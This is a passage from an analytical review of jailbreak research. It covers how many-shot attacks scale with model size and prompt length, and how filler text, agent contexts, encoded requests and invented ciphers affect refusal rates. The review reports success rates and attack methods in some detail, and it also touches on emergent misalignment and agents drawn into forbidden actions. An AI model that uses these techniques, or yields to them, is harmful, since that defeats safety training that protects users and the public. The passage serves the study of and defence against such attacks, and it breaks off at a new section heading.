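Averaging is a fair approximation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied the "function vector", an internal signal that represents the task in the prompt. They extracted a vector for each example separately and found that a weighted sum of these closely matched the vector for the full prompt. Most of their tests used 3 to 10 examples, with a preliminary check at 20. Later examples and those that made the task clearer tended to get more weight. The effect of each example also depended on the ones before it,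 whereas in the toy model the examples are independent.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) examined how models label sentences with invented words. In Qwen3-4B, the heads most selective for matching examples gave 34% to 36% of their attention to the opening token, whether the prompt held 12 examples or 18. Their total attention to the matching examples was also nearly constant. One head gave them 18% when there were six and 19% when there were nine. Dividing a nearly constant total among more examples is close to averaging, but the constant share for the opening token contradicts the second route to 1/n, which requires that share to shrink as examples are added.

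The computation was also spread over about 90 attention heads, whereas the toy model has one. Disabling any one of them lowered the correct label's log-probability advantage by at most 0.09, while disabling 20 together lowered it by 0.74. If a many-shot attack relies on a similarly large group, a developer may not be able to stop it by removing a single head.

In the toy model, extra shots make the head's output less noisy but leave its expected value unchanged. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) found something that looks more like accumulation. The task was to continue patterns such as A-B-A with arbitrary words. In Gemma 2 2B, going from one example to ten raised accuracy from 17% to 99%. Largely the same heads performed the task throughout, but the causal effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold.

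Wessel then copied the activity of 16 of these heads from a ten-example prompt into a prompt with no examples. Accuracy rose from 1% to 56%, so much of the mechanism was already in the weights and the examples mainly supplied its input. Wessel did not test harmful requests, but if compliance with them works the same way, safety training could suppress it without removing the mechanism behind it.

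Chen and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the end of a fixed harmful request and plotted them on a two-dimensional map that separates ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones. After one harmful shot, the request lay among the harmful prompts. It moved progressively toward the harmless side at 2, 4 and 8 shots, and at 16 it lay entirely on that side. This is the most direct evidence that a many-shot prompt gradually changes how a model represents the request. However, this change does not guarantee a harmful answer. In the same study, the attack succeeded against Qwen on only 22% of HarmBench requests even at 32 shots.

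Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as "implicit fine-tuning", in which reading harmful examples shifts the activations much as a training step on those examples would. Their derivation starts by writing the activations as if that step had already happened, so it assumes much of the equivalence it is meant to prove. Their formula also averages the step over the n examples. If the examples push in similar directions, the average is about as large for 16 examples as for 2, so under this formula the drift would keep growing only if the step size also grew with n.

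## Whether larger models need fewer examples

Anil and colleagues measured larger exponents on larger models, a result that the averaging account in the last section cannot explain. They expected many-shot attacks to work better as models grew, unless developers found a fix. This expectation combines two claims: that larger models learn faster from harmful examples, and that an attacker therefore needs fewer of them. The evidence for the first claim comes almost entirely from one company's models. Some results from open-weight models support the second claim, and others contradict it.

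### The Claude comparison

The main test used five models from the Claude 2.0 family, labeled by size from "tiny" to "huge". Anthropic has not published their parameter counts. All five had gone through reinforcement learning after pretraining. Anil and colleagues fitted a separate power law to each model and found that the larger models tended to have steeper lines and need fewer shots for the same result.

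"Many-shot Jailbreaking" shows the curves for each model size but not the fitted exponents. The curves measure negative log-likelihood, not how often each model size gave a harmful answer. The paper also doesn't name the test set. The plotted values lie roughly between 0.1 and 1, which fits the one-token answers to the personality questions but not the insult set, where the values are above 100. The paper refers readers to an appendix for insult results by size, but the curves there are for psychopathy questions. The published comparison therefore probably covers only yes-or-no questions about character, and its result may not carry over to requests for dangerous help.

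### What a steeper line is worth to an attacker

In the earlier invented example, C was 2, the floor K was zero and the attacker wanted a negative log-likelihood of 0.25. The number of shots needed is 8 raised to the power 1/α, which is 64 when α = 0.5. If a larger model has α = 0.6 and everything else stays the same, the attacker needs 32.

Safety training might also work better on the larger model and double its C to 4. The table adds this third case and gives the number of shots needed for a range of targets, rounded to the nearest whole number.

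| Target NLL | Small model (C = 2, α = 0.5) | Large model (C = 2, α = 0.6) | Large model, higher intercept (C = 4, α = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 32 | 102 |
| 0.125 | 256 | 102 | 323 |
| 0.0625 | 1,024 | 323 | 1,024 |
| 0.03125 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 3,251 |

With equal intercepts, a steeper line always reduces the number of examples an attacker needs, and the saving grows as the attacker sets a higher target. With the higher intercept, the large model is safer than the small one up to 1,024 shots and more vulnerable beyond that. A tester who stopped at 256 shots would conclude that the large model is safer, while an attacker who filled a million-token window would find it more vulnerable. A larger exponent therefore does not by itself mean that a larger model needs fewer examples at the prompt lengths people use.

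### An older family with the same exponent at every size

The same paper contains a result that pulls the other way. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues studied an older family of Anthropic models in four sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. They used the bounded power law, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, whose steepness changes along the curve. If K is zero, the slope on logarithmic axes after n shots is

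slope = −α · n / (n + n_c)

The line is almost flat while n is far below n_c. Its slope is −α/2 at n = n_c and approaches −α only when n is far above n_c.

On the psychopathy questions, this curve fitted each model size well, even with few shots. Anil and colleagues then used the fits to work out which combinations of size and shots give the same negative log-likelihood, and found that a small model with many shots matches a large model with few. These trade-off curves are the most direct published statement that size can replace examples, but they don't include parameter counts, so outsiders cannot calculate how many fewer shots an attacker needs when a model doubles in size. Extending the curves would also be risky, because the bounded law made the worst predictions in the comparison by Arora and colleagues.

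For two harmless tests, Anil and colleagues fitted a single formula to all the sizes at once. One was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, with up to about 128 shots. The other was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with up to about 16. With N for the number of parameters, the joint law is

NLL(n, N) = Cₙ·(1 + n/n_c)^(−αₙ) + C_N·(1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

The first term depends only on the number of shots. The second term, which replaces the floor K, depends only on model size and is lower for larger models. Under this law, every model has the same exponent αₙ, and going from 10 shots to 20 lowers the negative log-likelihood by the same amount in each.

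A lower floor alone reduces the number of shots needed. In another invented case, the first term is 2 divided by the square root of n for both models, and the floor is 0.5 for the small model and 0.125 for the large one. To reach 0.75, the small model needs 64 shots and the large one about 10. To reach 0.5, the large model needs about 28 shots, while the small one never reaches it. Larger models can therefore need far fewer examples without learning from them any faster.

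In this case, a difference in floors could also be mistaken for a difference in exponents. Between 1 and 64 shots, the small model's value falls from 2.5 to 0.75 and the large model's from 2.125 to 0.375. Straight lines through these points on logarithmic axes have slopes of −0.29 and −0.42, although the true exponent is 0.5 for both. A difference in n_c could have a similar effect. With α = 0.6, a model with n_c = 4 has a slope of −0.48 at 16 shots, and one with n_c = 16 has a slope of −0.30. Anil and colleagues don't say whether their fits for the Claude 2.0 family allowed for either difference.

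The joint law failed on the psychopathy questions, so it cannot fully replace the finding about exponents. One possible reason is that size helps in different ways on different tests. A larger model is more likely to solve a mathematics problem whatever the prompt contains, and a lower floor captures this well. A question about one's own ruthlessness takes no knowledge to answer, so any advantage of size has to appear elsewhere, perhaps in how quickly the model adopts the pattern. Nobody has tested this guess on these models. The failure is also weak evidence against the idea that a many-shot attack is only ordinary learning from harmful examples, because one formula for shots and size did not fit both kinds of test.

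### Open-weight models disagree

Kim and colleagues made the most extensive independent comparison. They attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 and three Llama models with up to 512 harmful examples of about 250 tokens each, enough to fill a 128,000-token window. They used 50 requests that models had refused when asked directly, shuffled the examples five times and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The table gives the average success rates for prompts that opened with an ordinary instruction to be helpful.

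| Model | 128 shots | 256 shots | 512 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 10% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2% | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6% | 4% | 78% |

At 512 shots, the largest Qwen model was the most resistant in its family, while the largest Llama model was the only vulnerable one in its family. With only 50 requests, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, but the gaps between the largest and smallest models are much wider. The order within each family was the same under two other opening instructions that encouraged compliance. Using one of these instructions, Kim and colleagues also filled the context window with either 128 long examples or 2,048 short ones. The Qwen rates again fell as model size increased, and the 70B model was the only Llama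 model that gave harmful answers.

The order did not hold at every length. In a test with examples about privacy violations, attacks with 256 shots succeeded on 100% of requests against Llama-3.2-3B, 1% against the 8B model and 2% against the 70B model. When the examples filled the context window, at around 1,000 shots, the success rates were 0% for the two smaller models and 89% for the largest. Someone who tested only one of these lengths could have concluded that larger Llama models are less vulnerable, or more vulnerable, depending on the length they chose.

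Results for even smaller models are mixed. Kim and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B resisted harmful examples about as well as most other models in its family. At about 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with around 40% of requests, while the 7B model complied with fewer than 2%. Overall, though, Kim and colleagues describe both small models as less vulnerable to harmful examples than the larger models in their families, so even among Qwen models, vulnerability may not consistently rise or fall with size.

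Smaller comparisons give little support for a general trend. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, the larger of the two Qwen2.5 models again did slightly better at 256 shots. Wei and colleagues found almost no difference between two sizes of Vicuna. Arora and colleagues ran jailbreak tests on a wide range of model sizes, but their main results concern how well each formula fits each model, not how many shots each model needs.

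None of this directly contradicts the Claude result, because success rates and negative log-likelihood can change independently. On Llama-3.1-8B, Kim and colleagues saw the negative log-likelihood fall steadily as they added examples while the success rate stayed near zero. A larger model could have a steeper curve and still refuse more often, and the refusals matter more than the curve to someone worried about misuse.

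Experimental setup can also matter more than model size. Kim and colleagues recorded a 0% attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B at every shot count from 1 to 512 under the ordinary instruction, while Chen and colleagues recorded 63.5% for a model of the same name and size. The two teams used different requests, examples and judges, and the choice of figure could change how the model compares with larger or smaller ones.

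### Size or training

Comparing models of different sizes also means comparing their training, unless the developer trained them all in the same way. Safety training in particular can differ between a small model and the flagship of the same family. Kim and colleagues name this as a limitation of their work, since the developers of open-weight models often don't disclose how they trained them.

The Llama results show how much training could matter. Meta had described a defence against many-shot attacks that it considered effective up to 256 shots. Attacks on Llama-3.1-70B succeeded 4% of the time at 256 shots, which fits that description, and 78% of the time at 512, which suggests that the protection did not extend much further. The 0% success rate on the smaller models may mean that the defence worked better on them, or that they were too weak to follow a prompt of that length.

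Kim and colleagues ran the Qwen models with a method that extends the range of positions a model can handle. If the method worked less well on the 7B model than on the 72B one, the 7B model's jump from 10% to 92% near the end of the context window might have little to do with how fast it learns from examples.

The same safety training may affect models of different sizes differently. Arora and colleagues trained small transformers of up to 114 million parameters on artificial text from five sources. They then fine-tuned each model on one source, which made the other four less probable at the outset, much as safety training makes a compliant speaker less probable. Past a certain amount of fine-tuning, the favored source suddenly became dominant, and larger models needed more fine-tuning to reach that point. Applied to chatbots, this would mean that the same safety data suppresses harmful behavior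 less in a larger model, so fewer examples bring it back even if each example has the same effect. The models were tiny and the text artificial, but Arora and colleagues gave every size the same computing budget. When they instead gave every size the same number of training steps, the small models were undertrained, which exaggerated the effect of size.

Results differ on whether training can also explain a difference in exponents. In the experiments by Anil and colleagues, safety training changed mainly the intercept. If that holds generally, different exponents must come from something else, and size is the natural candidate. But *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples flattened the line, changing the slope on insults from −0.013 to 0.001. The number of parameters stayed the same, so training alone can change the exponent.

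The claim about exponents therefore rests on a single set of private models, whose training outsiders cannot inspect, and probably on one kind of question. It is plausible because larger models are often better at learning from examples in general. A stronger test would give the same safety training to several sizes of one open base model and fit curves before and after that training, with a separate floor for each size. The evidence does not yet support a general rule that larger models need fewer examples to comply with harmful requests.

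### Narrow examples and broad misbehavior

Larger models might also draw wider conclusions from the same examples, which would make them more vulnerable. Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behavior from one narrow subject to others. Researchers first studied it as an effect of fine-tuning, and at least one early attempt to reproduce it with examples in the prompt failed.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues later produced a related effect without any harmful examples in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless facts about Hitler's life, written as first-person answers. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. On five unrelated questions, about topics such as gender roles and what it would do as ruler of the world, its alignment score fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. On a broader set of 38 questions,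 the score fell less, from about 91 to 74.

Berczi and colleagues repeated the test on two other open models. Llama, with 70 billion parameters, adopted the persona fastest, followed by Qwen3-Next 80B and then GPT-OSS 120B. If size alone made models need fewer examples, the order would be reversed, but the models come from three developers, so the order could equally reflect their training. How models compared also depended on the persona. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 kept a higher alignment score than Llama when the facts were about Hitler. But when the facts were about the villain of the first *Terminator* film, GPT-4.1 gave villainous answers about 44% of the time after one example and 70% to 79% of the time after more, while Llama reached about 30% after 32.

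Three other sets of facts, about German cities, Israeli dishes and birds, produced essentially no change of persona with up to 90 examples, although fine-tuning on the same material had changed the persona in earlier work. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples must point to a character who is well represented in the model's training data. If so, how well the training data covers that character could matter more than the model's size.

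Evidence of a size effect is better for fine-tuning on narrow bad behavior, which changes a model's weights. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports in its supplement that the effects were stronger in larger and more capable models. After training on insecure computer code, GPT-4.1 misbehaved more broadly than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, and GPT-4o-mini hardly did so at all. The researchers argue that a model has to infer the malicious intention behind the data, which they consider too advanced for weak models. The same reasoning could apply to examples in a prompt, but they did not test that.

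Even for fine-tuning, the effect is not universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent broad misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, concentrated in the DeepSeek and Qwen families above 200 billion parameters. Severity rose with model size (correlation 0.67). If each model counts as one data point, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.90, so the link with size could be weak or very strong.

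## Long prompts as a weakness apart from their examples

The explanations so far assume that a many-shot prompt works through its examples. But hundreds of examples also make the prompt very long, and a model might refuse less reliably at the end of any long prompt. Models that learn better from examples are easier to attack if that learning is what makes them comply. If models comply because their safety training is less effective on long inputs, however, the attack exploits a shortfall in capability that might shrink as models improve.

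### Length against the number of examples

Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of examples. They built three sets of harmful examples: 128 of about 1,000 tokens each, 512 of about 250 tokens, and 2,048 of about 64 tokens. Each set fills roughly 128,000 tokens, so the number of examples varies sixteenfold while the total length stays about the same. The prompts opened with an instruction encouraging the model to comply.

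At full length, fitting more examples into the same space did not help the attacker. As the number of examples increased, the success rate fell from 88% to 85% to 80% on Llama-3.1-70B, and from 92% to 87% to 64% on Qwen2.5-7B.

The attack succeeded far more often with longer prompts. With the 1,000-token examples, its success rate on Qwen2.5-7B was 4% at about 8,000 tokens, 14% at 32,000 and 92% at 128,000. The rise was abrupt. With 250-token examples, doubling the prompt from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens raised the success rate from 7% to 87% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 85% on Llama-3.1-70B. Kim and colleagues concluded that context length matters more than the number of examples, and placed the jump near 2¹⁷ (131,072) tokens.

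Their data support a narrower claim, because only two of the six main models showed the jump clearly. The other four never exceeded about 14% at full length with any of the three sets. Llama-3.1-70B's rate also did not change consistently with length. With the 64-token examples, it was 68% at about 8,000 tokens, 23% at 32,000 and 80% at 128,000.

The jump also comes as prompts reach the limit of the models' context windows, so it may have more to do with that limit than with length itself. Kim and colleagues tested one model with a far larger context window, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its safety filters switched off. The attack success rate peaked at 46% with four harmful examples and was 31% with 512, with no sharp rise for the longest prompts.

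The finding that prompts of equal length succeed equally often does not rule out learning from the examples. A harmful answer of 1,000 tokens gives the model more evidence of compliant behavior than one of 64 tokens. In Wolf and colleagues' theory, this evidence builds up sentence by sentence, so 128 long answers could provide about as much as 2,048 short ones.

### Replacing the harmful examples with filler

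In a stronger test, Kim and colleagues replaced the harmful content with harmless questions and answers, essays, or meaningless Latin-like text that filled the same context window. The table shows the success rates at full length for the two vulnerable models.

| Content of the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 512 harmful examples | 87% | 85% |
| Half harmful, half harmless examples | 50% | 68% |
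| 512 harmless examples | 71% | 33% |
| One harmless example, repeated | 8% | 85% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 10% | 76% |
| Meaningless prose | 18% | 95% |
| Essays | 68% | 15% |

On Llama-3.1-70B, meaningless prose worked better as a jailbreak than harmful examples did. That prose could not teach a model to answer harmful requests, so this result is the study's best evidence that something besides learning from harmful examples helps these attacks succeed.

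Length alone doesn't explain the results, though, because the rates range from 8% to 87% in one column and from 15% to 95% in the other. The effect of each filler also depended on the model. Essays were effective on Qwen and weak on Llama, while the reverse was true of meaningless prose. Content clearly matters, but neither simple explanation predicts its effect.

Some of the effects appear even in short prompts. One harmless example of about 250 tokens raised the success rate on Llama-3.1-70B from 3% to 83%. Kim and colleagues suggest that models pick up a general tendency to respond, whatever the content. Such a tendency is closer to learning from examples than to a failure to handle long inputs.

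All the filler prompts also opened with the instruction that encouraged compliance. On its own, this instruction got harmful answers from Llama-3.1-70B about 3% of the time and from Qwen2.5-7B about 10% of the time. Adding filler made it much more effective, but the tests do not show that filler alone can overcome a refusal. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) also found that surrounding a harmful request with harmless text raised success rates, and that the request's position affected them.

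### How safety behavior could fade

As a prompt grows, each part of it tends to get a smaller share of the model's attention, so a harmful request might have less influence on the decision to refuse. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested this idea on guard models, separate models that flag harmful text. They hid a harmful passage in neutral Wikipedia text, and the average detection rate fell from 76% to 25% as the total length grew from about 250 words to 32,000.

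They then removed the neutral text and repeated the harmful passage until it filled the same space. Detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from the shrinking share of harmful text (dilution), and a smaller part came from length. In the six guard models they examined more closely, attention to the harmful passage dropped by a factor of three to five under dilution. Showing the guards only the harmful passage raised detection from 48% to 70%, while showing them an equal amount of random filler lowered it to 24%.

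A guard model only classifies text, so these results may not carry over to a chatbot's own refusals. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) offers more direct evidence. It measured an internal signal associated with refusal and found that it weakened as the model's own reasoning grew longer, but hardly changed for harmless requests.

Dilution explains the filler results better than it explains ordinary many-shot attacks. A prompt with 512 harmful examples is harmful throughout, so a model that reacted to the share of harmful text should refuse more often as the prompt grows. Dilution could still weaken the effect of the final request or the standing instructions, but nobody has shown that many-shot attacks succeed this way.

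### The case for learning

Two results from Anil and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the examples. The attack was more effective when the examples covered mixed topics, and correct answers to harmless questions became more probable as examples were added, along curves similar to the attack's. The second result is hard to reconcile with a general breakdown over long prompts, because the model's answers improved as the prompt grew.

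Kim and colleagues found that harmful examples made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to give harmful answers before its assistant training, while harmless examples did not. This is the pattern we would expect if the model learns from the examples. In the assistant version, harmful examples were less effective than before and harmless ones were more effective. Assistant training may have suppressed the response to harmful examples while creating a different weakness, in which case both explanations could be correct for different prompts.

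Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, extend the Bayesian account to prompts that mix harmful examples with benign ones, such as refusals. With k examples, of which a share r is harmful, they write

log odds = log(λ / (1 − λ)) + k·(rα − (1 − r)β)

Here λ is the prior probability of harmful behavior, α is the average evidence for it from a harmful example, and β is the average evidence against it from a benign one. Adding examples helps the attacker only if rα is greater than (1 − r)β, where r is the share of harmful examples. If α and β are equal and fewer than half the examples are harmful, the model becomes safer as the prompt gets longer. If length alone made the attack work, the share of harmful examples would not matter and a longer prompt would always help the attacker.

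Zhang and colleagues report that attack success rose with the share of harmful examples on several models that handle images as well as text. Kim and colleagues report mixed results. On Llama-3.1-70B, the success rate fell from 85% to 68% to 33% as the harmful share fell from all to half to none. On Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 87% to 50% and then rose to 71% over the same steps.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

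A decisive experiment would vary the number of harmful examples and the prompt length independently. One series of prompts would stay at 32,000 tokens while the number of harmful examples rose from 0 to 100, with neutral text filling the remaining space. Another would keep 30 harmful examples and add neutral text until the prompt grew from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. If the model is learning from the examples, the attack's success rate should rise in the first series and change little in the second. If safety weakens as prompts get longer, the success rate should rise in the second series.

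Using examples of refusals would distinguish the explanations more clearly, because they predict opposite results. As the examples accumulate, a model that learns from them should refuse more, while a model whose safety weakens with prompt length should refuse less. The prompts would need an ordinary opening instruction, and the model's context window would have to be several times longer than the longest prompt so that nearing its limit didn't affect the result. A parallel test on harmless tasks would show whether the model was still processing the prompt properly.

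The experiments by Kim and colleagues come close to separating the effect of length from that of harmful examples. Their half-harmful prompts contain fewer harmful examples at the same length, but harmless examples fill the remaining space, and these had effects of their own. The experiments also never added neutral text while keeping the number of harmful examples fixed, so within each set that number grew with length. In research on finding facts in long texts, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) notes that earlier studies had also varied length and content together. When it separated them, statements that competed with the right answer caused most of the loss in performance, and length caused little.

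### Whether newer models hold up better

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with prompts that contained no harmful examples. They placed 100 harmful requests from AdvBench inside 0, 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from books. The request appeared word for word in the "explicit" version, while the "implied" versions split it into incomplete pieces that the model had to combine. The table shows how often the answer did not fulfil the harmful request. The implied figures are averages over three ways of splitting the request.

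| Model | Explicit, no books | Explicit, 64,000 tokens | Implied, no books | Implied, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 91% | 24% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 100% | 72% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 91% | 8% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 6% |
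| Average of all 15 | 100% | 95% | 55% | 42% |

Most models barely changed on explicit requests as inputs grew longer, so a general collapse of refusal over long inputs is not typical of these models, at least up to 64,000 tokens. Implied requests were much more dangerous, but most of that danger was present without any books in the prompt. Length lowered the average by another 13 points, and nearly all of that drop occurred by 16,000 tokens.

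A newer or more capable model did not always refuse more steadily. Newer models were safer in OpenAI's line, but in Google's Flash line the newer model did worse than its predecessor on both kinds of request at 64,000 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller of the two Claude models, lost 4 points on implied requests, while Sonnet lost 29.

The scoring also counts an answer as safe if the model failed to find the request, which may have inflated some safety scores. When Fu and colleagues gave the open model GPT-oss-20b harmless explicit requests, its accuracy fell from 95% to 75% at 64,000 tokens. But it pieced together harmless implied requests at least 95% of the time at every length, while its safety on harmful ones fell from 89% to 48%. It could evidently combine the pieces but still failed to refuse, a problem that better reading of long texts would not fix. Longer reasoning helped. At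 64,000 tokens, the larger GPT-oss-120b was safe on 12% of implied requests with low reasoning effort and 63% with high effort.

Training on longer texts might make safety easier to override. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained small models on the same amount of text with different context windows. Performance on questions that had to be answered from memory peaked at a window of about 2,000 tokens and then declined. They also fine-tuned Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters with eight documents attached to each question. When more of these documents were relevant, the models later made better use of helpful documents, but misleading ones also fooled them more easily.

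Uzunoglu and colleagues did not test refusals. If safety training works like other knowledge stored in the weights, prompts could override it more easily in models that rely more on their prompts. Better handling of long contexts would then fix one weakness but make this one worse.

### Long agent tasks

Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, accumulate long contexts in normal use. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of random text to harmful agent tasks. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high, and GPT-4.1-nano's rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the paper gives the final rate as about 10% in the abstract and as half the starting rate in the results.

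These changes are poor measures of safety because the agents were also becoming less able to complete tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its refusals. Grok 4 Fast refused less, but its score on harmless tasks had dropped to zero by 200,000 tokens.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on simulated office and software tasks in which a user or the environment tried to draw the agent into a forbidden action. The share of tasks that ended in a forbidden action grew with the number of turns allowed. It was 5% after one turn and 22% after the full conversation for GPT-4o, 12% and 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0% and 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the safest model tested. Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, reached 7% after the full conversation, well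 below the newer Haiku.

More turns also give the attacker more attempts and chances to adapt. When Asif and colleagues stopped the simulated user from seeing the agent's replies, GPT-4o's rate halved to 11%. The user could still keep asking, so the remaining increase over a single turn could come from repeated attempts rather than length.

Tools can weaken refusals without a long context. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before anyone told the model to use it. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) attributes more of the effect to dilution. In its tests on models that handle images and text, accumulated tool output made the original harmful request less prominent. Repeating the request just before the final answer restored some of the refusals.

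## Encoded requests and the skill a jailbroken model keeps

Some jailbreaks fail on weak models because the models cannot understand them. The clearest example is an encoded request, since a model that cannot decode it gives no harmful answer, however poor its safety training. Vulnerability to these attacks depends more directly on capability than vulnerability to many-shot attacks does. These attacks also raise the question of how well a model still works after a successful jailbreak.

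### Two ways for safety training to fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to two causes, one of which it called "competing objectives". (This is a different Wei from the one behind the In-Context Attack.) Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these goals against each other. For example, the prompt might require a style of answer that rules out an ordinary refusal. The model must then either break a harmless-looking instruction or answer the request.

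The other cause is "mismatched generalization". The pretraining data is far larger and more varied than the safety training data, so the model picks up abilities that safety training never covered, such as reading unusual encodings. When a harmful request is written in one of these encodings, the model can understand and answer it but may not have learned to refuse it.

The researchers tested the idea by trying 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing and labelled every answer by hand as harmful, refused or unclear. A prompt that forbade the usual wording of refusals got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 25% of the requests. When the researchers inverted the prompt's rules, the rate fell to 0%, so the effect depended on the content of the instructions and not just their presence.

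Combinations of attacks worked best. The strongest succeeded on 94% of the original 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3. On a separate set of 317 requests, it succeeded on 93% and 87%, respectively. An attacker who picked the best method for each of the original 32 requests would have succeeded on all of them, on all three models. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that attacks a model resists individually can still succeed when combined.

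The evidence for the two causes is indirect. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt could not inspect how the companies had trained their models, so they could only show that attacks designed around each cause tended to work.

### Weak models that are safe by accident

Comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 shows the link with capability most clearly. The table shows how both models responded to the same 32 requests when they were written in a common computer encoding and when they were placed inside a popular role-play prompt.

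| Attack | Outcome | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded request | Harmful answer | 3% | 34% |
| | Refusal | 6% | 66% |
| | Unclear | 91% | 0% |
| Role-play | Harmful answer | 97% | 75% |
| | Refusal | 3% | 19% |
| | Unclear | 0% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly ever refused encoded requests, but it mostly failed to understand them, even when they were harmless. GPT-4 refused far more often but still gave more than ten times as many harmful answers. Judged only by the attack's success rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have seemed the safer model.

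With role-play, the order was reversed, and the more capable model was somewhat more resistant. OpenAI had also given that model more safety training, so the improvement may have nothing to do with capability. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, and the researchers found evidence that Anthropic had trained it to do so, but it still gave harmful answers to 38% of the encoded requests.

The researchers argue that larger models alone will not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do, which stays the same at any size. Mismatched generalization could get worse, because safety training has to cover each new ability. They point to an encoding that GPT-4 could not yet follow reliably, with 62% of its answers unclear, and suggest that GPT-5 might be able to follow it.

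Results from 2026 show that newer models still have the weakness found in the models of 2023. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) used a helper model to rewrite harmful requests as mathematical problems. On HarmBench, two versions of the attack succeeded on average 42% and 37% of the time against the GPT-5 family. Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers to 58% to 67% of the encoded requests, but it also did so for 16% of requests with no encoding, so its safety training may have been weaker in general. The study attributes the attack's success to how thoroughly the helper reworked the request, not to the mathematical notation itself. If so, the attack depends on the ability to write the problem as well as the target's ability to solve it.

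### Teaching a model an invented code

A developer can train a model to refuse requests in the codes it already knows. Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, got around such training by inventing new codes. Their prompt explains a made-up code, gives some translated examples, and then poses the harmful request in that code. The model replies in code, and the attacker translates the reply back.

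Like a many-shot attack, this attack depends on in-context learning, but its examples are harmless and only teach the model a skill, so a filter that looks for harmful examples would find none.

Huang and colleagues varied the difficulty of the code, and on the smaller models the attack's success rate rose and then fell as the code got harder. When the code was close to ordinary English, the models understood the request and often refused it. When it was very hard, they produced gibberish or unhelpful replies. The attack worked best in between, where a model could still use the code but no longer refused reliably. More capable models could handle harder codes, and the attack generally worked best on them at a higher level of difficulty.

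A request counts as a success here if at least one of several attempts, each with a new code, got a harmful answer. A language model judged the answers, and people then removed the false positives. The last column gives the result for 11 older encodings, counting a request as a success if any of them worked.

| Model | HarmBench | Attempts | AdvBench (50 requests) | Attempts | Older encodings, HarmBench |
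|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 20 | 92% | 21 | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 20 | 94% | 6 | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20 | 94% | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.1% | 36 | 88% | 47 | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 40 | 66% | 39 | 28.1% |

### Whether the attack is stronger on stronger models

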